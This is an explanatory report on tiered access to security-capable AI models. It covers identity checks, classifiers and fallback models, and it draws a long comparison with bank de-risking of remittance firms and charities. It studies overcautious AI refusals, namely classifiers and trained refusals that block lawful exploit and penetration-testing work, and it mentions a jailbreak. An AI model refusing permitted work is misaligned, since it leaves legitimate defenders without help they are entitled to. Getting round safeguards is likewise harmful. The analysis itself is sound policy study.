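# Tiered access to dual-use AI models and the exclusion of legitimate security researchers

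## How AI companies restrict security work by tier

By the autumn of 2026, several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ran access programmes, which give verified users fewer blocks or stronger models for security work. Each level of a programme is a tier, with its own entry requirements and permitted activities. Customers who have proved who they are and what work they do can ask a model to write code that breaks into a program and, at the highest tiers, to help try it against a live system. Unverified customers often get a refusal, a delay or an answer from a weaker model.

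The companies built these tiers because their models had become very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a restricted model called Claude Mythos Preview, reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that let an outsider misuse software), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Six weeks later, Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand. A tool that finds flaws this quickly is very useful to the people who repair software and equally useful to people who want to break into it.

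### Why the same request can come from a defender or an attacker

Most security work is dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. After a software maker publishes a fix for a flaw, a hospital technician may want a working exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw, to check that the patched server resists it. An attacker wants the same exploit to use on unpatched servers. An analyst takes malware apart to learn how to detect it, and a criminal may do so to reuse its techniques. A thorough test of a login system includes trying guessed and stolen passwords, as an attacker would, but with the owner's permission. A defender is anyone who does authorised work to protect systems, from a large vendor's security team to a lone bug hunter.

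The wording of a request rarely shows whether a defender or an attacker is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from someone who wants to fix the flaws or someone who wants to exploit them. The model usually cannot confirm that the code belongs to the user.

Anthropic has published detailed categories for such requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the general public. It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as building ransomware, and intends to allow plainly benign work, such as fixing known flaws or reading security logs. Two categories fall in between. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning publicly reachable systems, and "high-risk dual use" includes writing exploits and penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in). The hospital technician's exploit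 and the attack on the login system both count as high-risk, and Fable 5's filters are meant to stop them. Taking malware apart counts as benign, but Anthropic prohibits debugging it, though the two activities can be very similar. The company concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading antivirus software.

According to Anthropic, legitimate high-risk requests differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The companies cannot reliably determine either from the text of a request, so they try to establish both beforehand.

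### The path of a request

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes an example in which a user points the model to a published flaw in React Server Components, part of a widely used toolkit for building websites, and asks for a working exploit with written instructions. The model's response depends largely on what the user did before asking.

Applicants first go through an identity check. When a company applies to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme, it fills in a form, and then Persona, an identity-verification firm, contacts it and checks the business. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Banks run similar checks on a customer's identity and business,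 called know-your-customer (KYC) checks. LSEG's *KYC Verification* says these usually involve a government ID, proof of address, sometimes a photograph, and a search of sanctions lists.

After an applicant is approved for a tier, someone still has to turn it on. OpenAI leaves the looser restrictions off by default for the organisation and, in the app for its coding tool Codex, for each request. A verified researcher who overlooks the setting faces the same restrictions as an unverified user.

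A classifier then checks the request. This automatic filter is separate from the main model and scores requests or answers for signs of misuse. The user's tier determines how much the filter lets through. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filter also checks files, search results and anything else the model reads, so material the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic also sets the filter to catch some requests that it would prefer to allow. It calls this range of requests the "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A harmless request caught in this margin is a false positive, the term for any legitimate request, applicant or customer that a system wrongly treats as suspicious.

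In the React example, an unverified user of GPT-5.5 either saw a notice that the system had flagged the chat or was refused and offered something safer, such as a scanner for affected versions. A verified user got the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asked to run a command on a live website through the same flaw, the verified user's model also refused. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive and open to a small set of partners, built the attack tool and showed that it worked on a local test server. These exchanges are OpenAI's own illustration, and actual results vary more. OpenAI now suggests that new business customers try the same React request to test whether their access works, but warns that it may not succeed.

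An automated block is any automatic refusal, slowdown or diversion of a request to a weaker model. When Fable 5's filter catches a request about attack techniques, Anthropic's system by default re-runs it on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and labels the answer. The rest of the conversation stays on the older model unless the user switches back. Opus 4.8 has its own filters, and Anthropic warns that it may block the request too. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, gave Reuters an example, which teiss carried: a college student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in a software package gets an answer from the older model. Anthropic has since changed what it blocks. On Claude Opus 5, a later model, it lets anyone look for flaws in source code and blocks the search only in compiled programs, where attackers more often need it.

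OpenAI can also slow a user down. After a series of requests that look risky, it may temporarily run extra checks on every request from the account, including those unrelated to security, and offer a faster, less capable model in the meantime. If the account passes a certain threshold, it can temporarily lose all access. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can lose access this way if it has not given each of its users a separate identifier.

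A model may refuse a request even after the filter is removed, because its developer trained it to. OpenAI tells approved customers to expect both kinds of obstacle. The difference matters to anyone running a programme because loosening a filter does not change trained refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the company's lower tier removes the filters, but the general model behind them still refuses jobs such as penetration tests of live systems.

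### How the programmes developed

In April 2025, Google limited Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, to selected organisations (CyberScoop, *Google hopes its experimental AI model can unearth new security use cases*). The current programmes began in 2026. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The pilot included an invitation-only route for teams that needed more permissive models.

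Anthropic was more restrictive. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The same month OpenAI added access tiers and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Two months later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two companies as doing roughly that, after organisations had lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos that spring.

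Campus Technology's *Anthropic Launches Opus 4.7 AI Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also began in April, with Claude Opus 4.7, the first model on which the company tested its new automatic filters. Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, was for people whose legitimate work the filters were blocking. The programme began as a way to correct false positives and later became a system of tiered access. On 9 June Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with its filters on, and limited the less restricted Mythos 5 to organisations it had approved.

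By August the complaints were public, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI divided Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers on 10 August. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that defenders could also use Mythos through security products that run it in the background and give the customer a patch or an alert, but don't let the customer prompt the model. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its verification programme with three tiers and assigned the Glasswing members to the top one.

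In July, Google reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners but did not publish how it chose them (TechRepublic, *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*, 2026). The Fairwind Program followed on 2 September. It had more than 650 participating partners, according to Google's vice president for security and privacy (Flynn, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, 2026). Google runs background checks on the organisations that apply (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*).

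The table shows the tiers as the three companies described them in autumn 2026.

| Programme and tier | Work it opens | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Sorting and checking reported flaws, malware analysis, incident response | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations |
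| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations |
| Google, Fairwind Program | Threat simulation, reverse engineering, malware analysis | Governments and other organisations |

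A higher tier may unlock more of the same model or give access to a different one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and the publicly sold Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so researchers without approval use that model with more of its abilities blocked. OpenAI gives its specialist models extra training, and the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red. OpenAI also restricts its general models by tier, keeping the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for users who have only Daybreak Blue.

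### Who may be wrongly kept out

Large institutions signed up early. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had done so by mid-April. Eight were banks or investment firms, and the rest were technology and security companies.

Those with more reason to worry tend to work alone or in small groups. Independent researchers look for flaws without an employer to vouch for them, and bug bounty hunters look for flaws that companies will pay them to report. Open-source maintainers, often volunteers, look after freely shared software that much of the world's commercial software depends on. A small testing firm may do the same work as a large one but hold fewer certificates. Hospitals and local authorities have a great deal to protect but often only a handful of security staff, if any.

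The companies have taken some steps to help these groups. Daybreak Blue and Defense Access both admit individuals. Flynn reports that Google has provided $36 million for 35 clinics, which have given free security help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities. OpenAI has announced a pilot to train state, local and tribal defenders and give them access to Daybreak. But being eligible to apply does little for a maintainer who cannot pass the identity check, or for a two-person testing firm in a tier that does not cover its work. Even an approved analyst may find that the classifier blocks the same lawful task every week.

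Each of these would be a wrongful exclusion, meaning that someone who meets the programme's stated purpose is denied access, loses it or faces lasting restrictions on it. A single false positive that clears on the second attempt is a nuisance but not a wrongful exclusion.

Banks faced a similar problem earlier with anti-money-laundering rules, which require financial firms to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. Some banks responded by de-risking, which means ending or refusing service to a whole class of customers instead of judging each customer's risk. Remittance firms and charities lost accounts as a result. AI companies have their own reason for caution, since one attacker who gets in may harm a company more than losing a hundred researchers. This leaves open how many legitimate defenders that caution keeps out and what would let them back in.

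## What anti-money-laundering rules did to remittance firms and charities

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international anti-money-laundering standards, asks banks to assess each customer's risk and adjust their checks to match. The rules do not tell banks to drop remittance firms or charities. Under FATF's definition, a bank de-risks when it acts "to avoid, rather than manage, risk", so closing an account on good evidence of crime does not count. The World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015) adopts the same definition.

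### How a case-by-case rule led to class-wide refusals

A remittance firm takes money from a customer in one country and pays it out to someone in another. It often works through agents, such as grocery shops and petrol stations, and needs bank accounts to collect their cash and send it on. US regulators call these firms money transmitters. Much of the detailed evidence on how banks treat them comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

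According to GAO's *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), US law requires a bank to check each customer's identity and work out what transactions the customer is likely to make. The bank must review customers it considers high-risk more closely and more often, and file a suspicious activity report when it can find no reasonable explanation for a transaction. It may keep a high-risk customer for years as long as it carries out the extra reviews.

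The extra work is expensive. A remittance firm pools its customers' transfers before they reach the bank, so the bank sees a large sum but not who sent it. Bank officials complained in GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) that the examiners who inspect banks for regulators expected them to know their customers' customers, which the regulations do not require. The account also earns little. Of 20 banks that told the World Bank they served remittance firms, 13 made less than 1% of their revenue from those firms. One American bank told GAO that these firms, unlike its other customers, bought no other products and referred no business.

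Between 2009 and 2015, according to GAO, the US government collected more than $5 billion in fines from financial institutions for breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American anti-money-laundering law. HSBC's 2012 settlement, which also covered sanctions violations, was more than $1.9 billion. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) describes a bank near the Mexican border that said it stayed out of one border town because a penalty for weak controls there could close the whole bank. Banks faced no comparable penalty for turning away an honest remittance firm and lost only the fees.

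Some invented figures show why this leads a bank to refuse the whole class. Suppose an account earns the bank $10,000 a year and routine checks cost $7,000, leaving $3,000. If the bank expects one such firm in a thousand to bring it a $10 million penalty each year, the expected cost is $10,000 per account, and the average account loses money. A closer inquiry might clear a particular firm, but if it costs $5,000 a year, the bank loses $2,000 even on an honest firm, so it does best to refuse them all without investigating. If the inquiry cost $1,000, the bank would earn $2,000 on each honest firm and would have a reason to investigate each one.

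Other banks can pressure a bank to drop remittance firms. A correspondent bank handles payments for another bank, usually in a different country, and may worry about that bank's customers, whom it has never met. Of the 25 banks in the World Bank's survey, three had lost correspondent accounts because they served remittance firms, and correspondents had asked another four to stop serving such firms. A bank that had assessed a firm carefully and wanted to keep it as a customer could still have to choose between that firm and its own access to foreign payments.

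Examiners added to the pressure, though banks' accounts of how much differ. Officials at one bank told GAO that examiners rated the bank high-risk after it went from one money-services customer to two. Officials at another said examiners had suggested that its deficiencies would disappear if it left certain lines of business. Two other banks said examiners had never told them which customers to avoid. The failings described in GAO's report include rating whole categories of customers as high-risk without assessing each one.

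Part of the problem was that nobody had said how much checking was enough. Some examiners told GAO that they did not know how much due diligence they could reasonably expect. Officials at two regulators defended the vagueness, saying that a fixed list would encourage banks to do only what was on it. That is a fair objection, but when the duty is open-ended and the fines are large, a cautious bank has reason to assume the strictest reading.

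The best-known British case began in 2013, when Barclays told most of the remittance firms it served that it would close their accounts. One of them was Dahabshiil, the largest sender of money to Somalia, where families depended on such firms because the country had almost no formal banks. Barclays had set new eligibility conditions for the whole sector, saying that some firms lacked proper checks and that criminals could use them to launder money or finance terrorism. Dahabshiil argued in the High Court in London that Barclays was abusing a dominant market position. In November 2013 it won an injunction that kept its account open until a trial, but the two sides settled the following April and Dahabshiil had to move its business elsewhere, so the lawsuit only delayed the closure.

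### What the surveys counted

In September 2014 the G20 asked the World Bank to find out how common such closures were. The World Bank sent online questionnaires to governments, banks and remittance firms in the G20 countries between May and August 2015. Thirteen of 19 governments, 82 of 501 remittance contacts and 25 of 3,000 banks (0.8%) replied. The World Bank treats the banks' answers as indications, not statistics.

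Twenty-four of the firms lost at least one account in 2010, and 45 did in 2014. Thirty-eight had notice of further closures, and 23 had no access to banking for themselves or their agents. These numbers are high, but they may overstate the problem because firms with a grievance had more reason to fill in the form. Of the 45 firms that lost an account in 2014, 29 also opened at least one that year. The World Bank could not work out the net effect of closures and openings.

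A firm's own record seems to have mattered little. Sixty-four of the 82 firms reported no sanctions or other enforcement action against them, and neither banks nor firms put money-laundering violations by the firms among their five main reasons for closures. Size didn't help either, as nine of the 15 large firms lost accounts in 2014, along with 19 of the 37 small ones. Both groups are small, but the World Bank pointed out that this goes against the usual assumption that a good reputation and spending on compliance protect a firm.

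The firms also reported what their banks had told them. Twenty-three said that banks did not want any remittance firm's name in their systems, even if the firm supposedly complied in full, for fear of attracting inspectors. The same number said that examiners had told their banks to stop serving all such firms. This evidence is second-hand, and a bank that wants to drop a customer may find it convenient to blame its regulator.

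A companion survey, the World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015), covered 110 banking authorities, 20 large banks and 170 smaller ones. According to the World Bank's summary, more than 69% of the authorities named remittance firms as the customers hit hardest when correspondents withdrew, and 44% named small and medium-sized domestic banks. The World Bank's private-sector arm, IFC (2017), found that 27% of the banks it surveyed, and 35% of those in Sub-Saharan Africa, had seen their correspondent relationships decline. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, welcomed the two World Bank surveys as crucial evidence that de-risking was real, but said they could not establish its full extent.

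Official counts are rarer than surveys, but they do not depend on who chooses to answer. In one such count, the Philippine central bank found that 33 foreign banks in 13 countries had closed 84 accounts belonging to 32 Philippine remittance providers, according to *WB*, an article in the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer.

Charities' trouble began in 2001, when FATF identified nonprofits as "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse. FATF later revised the standard, but banks still saw charities as risky and costly, as Hall (2017) noted in *Together Project Roundtable on Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*. Hall worked for the Charity & Security Network, an American group that speaks for nonprofits on these rules. The main survey comes from the same group, which reported that two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad had trouble with financial services (Charity & Security Network, 2017).

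That figure covers problems of varying severity. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* reports that 37% had transfers delayed and 33% paid higher fees, while banks refused to open accounts for 10% and closed the accounts of 6%. *Most U.S. aid groups working abroad hobbled by banking barriers* (Torbati, 2017) reports that 15% had such problems constantly or regularly, and that smaller organisations had them more often. So most of the affected charities kept their accounts but got worse service. This can still do serious harm, since some groups delayed or cancelled projects while they waited for money, but a count of account closures would miss it.

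GAO's surveys are the most careful of the group because GAO drew a representative sample of 406 American banks instead of relying on volunteers. The sample included the 115 banks that operate near the Mexican border, and the weighted response rate was 46.5%. GAO estimated that 80% of border banks had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk, with a confidence interval of 69% to 87%. Elsewhere, 93% of medium-sized banks had done so, but only 26% of small ones.

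These are shares of banks, and the share of accounts closed is far smaller. Two very large banks made most of the closures that respondents reported for 2016, and these came to less than half a percent of those two banks' accounts. Forty of the 86 banks that answered GAO's question about remittance firms had closed at least one such account in the three years, but that share is a poor guide to a given firm's chance of losing its account. At the end of 2016, 71 banks held 41,089 of these accounts. The 18 that gave figures for closures had closed 1,098 that year, including 601 at a single bank.

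A firm that does lose its account, however, can find it hard to get another. A regional firm told GAO it had called about 300 banks in one state and found two willing to take it. Another company lost its bank simply because it bought a business with a money-transmission licence.

GAO also asked the banks for their reasons and let them give more than one. The table shows the most common reasons. A dash means GAO did not list the reason among the most common for that decision.

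| Reason given by banks with remittance-firm customers | Closed accounts (40 banks) | Limited the number of accounts (29 banks) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports on the account | 30 | – |
| Customer did not supply information | 28 | – |
| Customer type drew more attention from regulators | 19 | 21 |
| Risk to the bank's reputation | 18 | 14 |
| Cost of compliance made the customer type unprofitable | 12 | 20 |
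| Bank could not manage the risk of the customer type | 12 | 19 |
| Customer type fell outside the bank's risk tolerance | – | 19 |

The banks that closed accounts mostly cited something the particular customer had done or failed to do, which is how the rules are supposed to work, while the banks that capped the number of accounts mostly cited the type of customer. A survey that counts only closures will therefore tend to pick up the justified cases, because most refusals based on customer type happen before an account is opened.

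### Alerts, reports and false positives

A suspicious activity report, the most common reason in the table, is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it looks. Banks use software to flag unusual transactions, and staff then investigate each alert. Representatives of border banks told GAO that the software often produced alerts that did not justify a report. For example, an importer of Mexican vegetables may wire money to a farmer who immediately withdraws it in cash to pay labourers, which looks like laundering.

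Some banks admitted to GAO that they had filed reports on activity they did not find suspicious, to avoid criticism from examiners. Three of the 19 border banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, which ranged from one to four. At such a bank, a farmer's harmless withdrawals could lead to an alert, then a precautionary report, then a closed account, without anyone having concluded that the farmer broke the law. GAO did not count how often this happened.

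The best-known figures on alerts come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 report by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks. The 19 banks surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so roughly 4% of alerts led to a report. Among the banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports led to one.

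The institute wanted lighter rules, and the figures support its case. That is no reason to dismiss them, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Multiplying the two percentages does not establish that fewer than two alerts in a thousand were useful, because the second is a median across only some of the banks, and investigators can search a database of filed reports without contacting the bank. An alert that staff dismiss in a few minutes may not affect the customer at all, and the alert counts do not show how many honest people lost accounts because of one. They also leave out the criminals whom the software missed, and without that information nobody can say whether a stricter or looser setting would have been better.

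### Estimates of cause and effect

Surveys record what banks and their customers say happened. Estimating what the rules caused requires comparing places or firms that were more exposed to them with those that were less exposed, and far fewer studies do this.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages, to study what happened when a country was put on a greylist of places with weak controls. The number of payments the country received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change. The paper found only limited evidence of any effect on trade or other flows between countries.

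The fall was more likely in payments from countries whose own controls were weak. This does not fit well with the simplest explanation, that strictly supervised banks in rich countries cut off poor countries. Payment counts also don't show whether a lost transfer was an honest one that a nervous bank refused or a criminal one that the listing rightly deterred. So the estimate is good evidence that official risk labels affect payments, but weaker evidence that they affect honest payments.

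Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar, writing for the Bank for International Settlements in 2020, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments grew. Banks withdrew more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit finance. This cross-country pattern fits the de-risking account, but banks may also find countries with weak controls unattractive for other reasons.

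*Broken Relationships* (Lea Borchert, Ralph De Haas, Karolin Kirschenmann and Alison Schultz, 2023) provides the strongest evidence of harm to ordinary businesses. It studies exporters in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost correspondent relationships. These firms exported less afterwards and made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, so their revenues and employment fell. This may be consistent with Collin and colleagues' finding that greylisting had almost no effect on trade. Greylisting has a mild effect across a whole country, and many firms there can pay through another bank. When a single bank loses a correspondent, the harm to its clients is severe but may barely change national trade figures.

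GAO built a model to see whether money-laundering risk helped explain where American banks closed branches. A county where banks filed 200 suspicious activity reports per billion dollars of deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a branch in the following year than a county with none. The most urban counties were also about 22 percentage points more likely to lose a branch than the most rural. GAO warned that its model could not isolate the effect of regulation, since many reports may mean heavy compliance work, a lot of crime or both. Of ten border banks it asked about branch closures, six said compliance had played no part.

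Evidence on prices is even thinner. The Center for Global Development's *Are Anti–Money Laundering Policies Hurting Poor Countries* (2015) compared how the cost of sending money from G20 countries to "high risk" and "less risky" destinations had changed since 2009. The cost had stayed almost flat for high-risk destinations and fallen by slightly more than one percentage point for less risky ones. The World Bank found that costs had risen over a year on 64% of the routes from Britain, including the one to Somalia, but it found no clear pattern linking the increases to account closures. High-risk countries are often expensive to serve for other reasons.

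### Where the money went

Customers still want to send money home after a bank closes their remittance firm's account. Of the 23 firms in the World Bank's survey that had no banking access, 17 kept operating regularly by using personal bank accounts, cash transport companies, or other remittance firms. The other six could not operate regularly.

GAO also interviewed 12 firms that sent money from the United States to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. All 12 said they had lost accounts in the previous ten years, either their own or their agents', and nine were moving at least some of the money by courier or armoured truck. Two of the four Somali firms had lost every corporate account. One firm serving Haiti had spent about $15,000 a month on bank transfers from its agents to its main account, and adding couriers and trucks raised this to about $90,000. The firms said they had mostly absorbed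 such costs, although some firms that GAO interviewed for its 2019 report had raised their prices.

Treasury officials told GAO they saw no evidence that the total volume of remittances had fallen, and the migrants GAO spoke to reported no great difficulty sending money, though some who sent it to Somalia worried about carrying cash to the firm's office. It seems that much of the money still arrived, but by a route that was more dangerous for the people handling it and harder for the authorities to see. How much moved to cash is unknown, because banks' reports to the government leave out transfers they make for remittance firms, and customs declarations of cash do not separate remittances from other money. GAO recommended that the Treasury find out whether the shift to cash was weakening its ability to detect financial crime.

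The Treasury came to accept that point in principle. Its 2023 de-risking strategy warned that pushing money out of the regulated system makes illicit finance harder to detect and sanctions easier to evade, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation but Lists Steps that Treasury Can* (2023). If so, a bank that drops a remittance firm to lower its own risk may increase the risk for everyone else.

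### The banks' defence

Banks say many of these closures were ordinary business decisions, and the U.S. Treasury's findings support this. The Treasury consulted more than three dozen organisations for its strategy, including banks, nonprofits and regulators. It said in a speech that it had found profitability to be the main factor in decisions to de-risk (U.S. Treasury, 2023).

Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, criticised the strategy for its weak insight into causes. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* noted that "profitability" includes the cost of anti-money-laundering checks. The finding therefore cannot show whether commerce or regulation drove the closures. A bank that closes a remittance account because heavy checks make it unprofitable is making a commercial decision, but the rules are the cause. Blaming profit was also convenient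 for the Treasury. According to Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-risking* (2023), its officials had for years attributed account closures to normal market forces, while banks referred complaints back to the Treasury.

The banks' better argument is that some of the danger was real. HSBC's failures let at least $881 million in drug money through undetected, according to GAO. Some small shops that offered money transfers did not know they had to register, and some split up large transfers at a customer's request without realising this was illegal. One border bank dropped exporters of used clothing because many people crossed from Mexico to buy the clothes by the pallet in cash, and the bank could not find out where the cash came from. A bank could act on any of these risks without being prejudiced against the customer. In the table above, 28 of the 40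 banks that closed accounts gave customers' failure to supply requested information as a reason.

Banks could, however, manage the risk of serving remittance firms if they organized the business around it. GAO's examination files include a community bank with 80 remittance firms as customers, whose examiners concluded that it was handling the risk appropriately. Examiners said that banks that did this well had trained staff and understood their customers' business. After a larger bank in one area dropped all its remittance firms, several smaller banks took them on for the fees, then closed the accounts when they discovered what the monitoring cost. So banks could check remittance firms, but the checks had a fixed cost that only a bank with many such customers could spread.

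### Attempts at correction

Regulators first tried to solve the problem with guidance. American agencies told banks not to close accounts based on customer type without evaluating the individual customer, and FATF repeated that its standards called for case-by-case decisions. This did little to change the calculation behind banks' decisions. GAO found in 2018 that US regulators had reviewed parts of their rules without assessing whether banks were dropping customers because they feared regulators. The World Bank reported that only six of 13 governments had issued guidance to banks on serving remittance firms. Two years after that report, Hall still described a "pervasive perception" of charities as risky.

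In 2021 FATF published a stocktake of the unintended consequences of its own standards, which covered de-risking, financial exclusion, the undue targeting of nonprofits and harm to human rights. In November 2023 it revised its recommendation on nonprofits, so that governments must now identify the organisations actually at risk of terrorist abuse and apply focused and proportionate measures to those. In February 2025 it rewrote its general rule on risk to require "proportionate" measures, and told countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where risk is low. It published new guidance on financial inclusion that June.

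These changes address a real fault, because FATF's own label had helped to mark charities as dangerous. But FATF's standards apply to governments and affect banks only through national law and the habits of individual examiners. The penalties for missing crime have stayed large, and they probably influence compliance officers more than FATF's changes do. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to failures in its anti-money-laundering programme and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

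Other proposals would change the bank's costs directly. The five banks in the World Bank's survey that had stopped serving remittance firms said they would return if governments supervised the firms better and regulators spelled out what managing the risk required. Some people GAO consulted in a later review favoured shared know-your-customer utilities, which would store information on customers' licences and internal controls centrally for any bank to consult. In the invented example above, this change would cut the cost of an inquiry from $5,000 to $1,000. Another proposal would have protected banks that serve remittance firms from enforcement, but US agencies rejected it because it could weaken efforts against money laundering and terrorist financing.

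It is harder to establish whether banks now behave differently than whether the rules have changed. Detecting a change in behaviour would require repeated counts of the same kinds of customer, including those that banks turned away, and most of the surveys described here ran only once. Such a comparison may become possible in Britain, where the financial regulator has reviewed account closures and the charity sector has run its own survey. In *Charity banking challenges report 2024*, Mills (2024) planned to repeat the sector's survey in early 2026, hoping that the results would reflect the banks' efforts.

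## Whether the comparison with banks holds for AI companies

A bank that dropped remittance firms was comparing a small fee with the cost of checks and a remote chance of a huge penalty. An AI company that decides who may use its model for exploit work faces a similar calculation. If it considers only its own money, it serves a customer when

m ≥ c + pL

Here m is the yearly margin the company would lose by refusing the customer, and c is the yearly cost of checking them. In a given year, p is the chance that someone traces serious misuse by that customer back to the company, and L is the loss that would follow. *Evaluating the Impact of AML/CFT Regulations* (McGough, 2016) gives a bank's expected value from a remittance account as p(π − C − F) + (1 − p)(π − C), where π is profit, C is compliance cost and F is the fine. This simplifies to π − C − pF, which is the same rule.

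As a hypothetical example, suppose an independent researcher brings in $400 a year, checks cost $150 and a serious incident would cost the company $5 million. The checks leave $250 to cover the risk, so the company breaks even if the annual risk of an incident is 1 in 20,000. If it puts the researcher's risk at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $500 and the company refuses her, although 9,999 in 10,000 such researchers would cause no incident that year. The company would accept a corporate client that brings in $200,000 a year with the same risk and checking cost, and that client would stay profitable until its risk reached about 1 in 25.

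This sum leaves out the researcher's value to public security. If she finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, the hospitals benefit and the company still earns $400. If wrongly refusing an honest applicant cost the company an amount w, perhaps as compensation, the company would admit her when m + (1 − p)w ≥ c + pL, which requires a w of slightly more than $250. At the same w, it would still refuse an applicant with a risk of 1 in 1,000, whose expected loss is $5,000.

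Refusing the researcher may still be right, because L includes only the company's loss, and the harm to everyone else may be much larger. If her work saves other people $3,000 a year, society gains from admitting her when an incident would do $20 million of damage, but loses when it would do $50 million. A company that would pay only a small part of the damage may admit too many people.

### Why a gatekeeper blocks too much

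*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani, 2002) analyzes this problem for internet service providers that are liable for their users' misconduct. In its example, each photograph on a website is worth 200, one in ten infringes copyright, and each infringing photograph that stays up costs 1,000 in penalties. Filter A catches 50% of the infringing photographs and removes no legal ones. Filter B catches 60% but also removes 10% of the legal ones. Each filter costs 20 per photograph.

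A website owner who hosts her own photographs chooses filter A, which leaves her 120 per photograph, compared with 110 under B. A hosting company that charges a flat fee loses nothing when B removes legal photographs, so it considers only the cost of the filter and the penalties. It chooses B, because these total 60 under B and 70 under A.

An AI company that charges a flat subscription fee has the same incentive to block too much with its classifier. Hamdani argues that lower penalties would not fully correct this, because a provider that loses nothing by removing an item will remove it to avoid even a small fine. The incentive is weaker when the provider takes a share of the revenue. An AI company that charges by usage is closer to that position, since a blocked request may cost it a sale.

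Hamdani argues that customers cannot easily see how strict a provider's filter is and mostly choose on quality and price, which weakens competition as a check on overcautious providers. A provider known for lax policing also attracts wrongdoers, which raises its costs. He notes that there is an economic case for making providers compensate users for wrongful removals, but US law largely gave providers immunity for such removals.

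The company could also charge the researcher $250 more. Banks sometimes pass compliance costs on to customers, according to *A Cost and Benefit Analysis of AML Implementation*. But a volunteer maintainer may not be able to afford the charge, while a criminal who expects a large ransom probably can.

### Where AI companies resemble banks

Banks paid heavily for failing to stop their customers' crimes. The nearest equivalent for an AI company came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order followed a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer to avoid problems complying. So a company can suffer a large loss because of what someone might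 do with its model, before anyone traces an attack to a customer, and this gives it a reason to tighten the filters for everyone. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the security researcher Katie Moussouris objected that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

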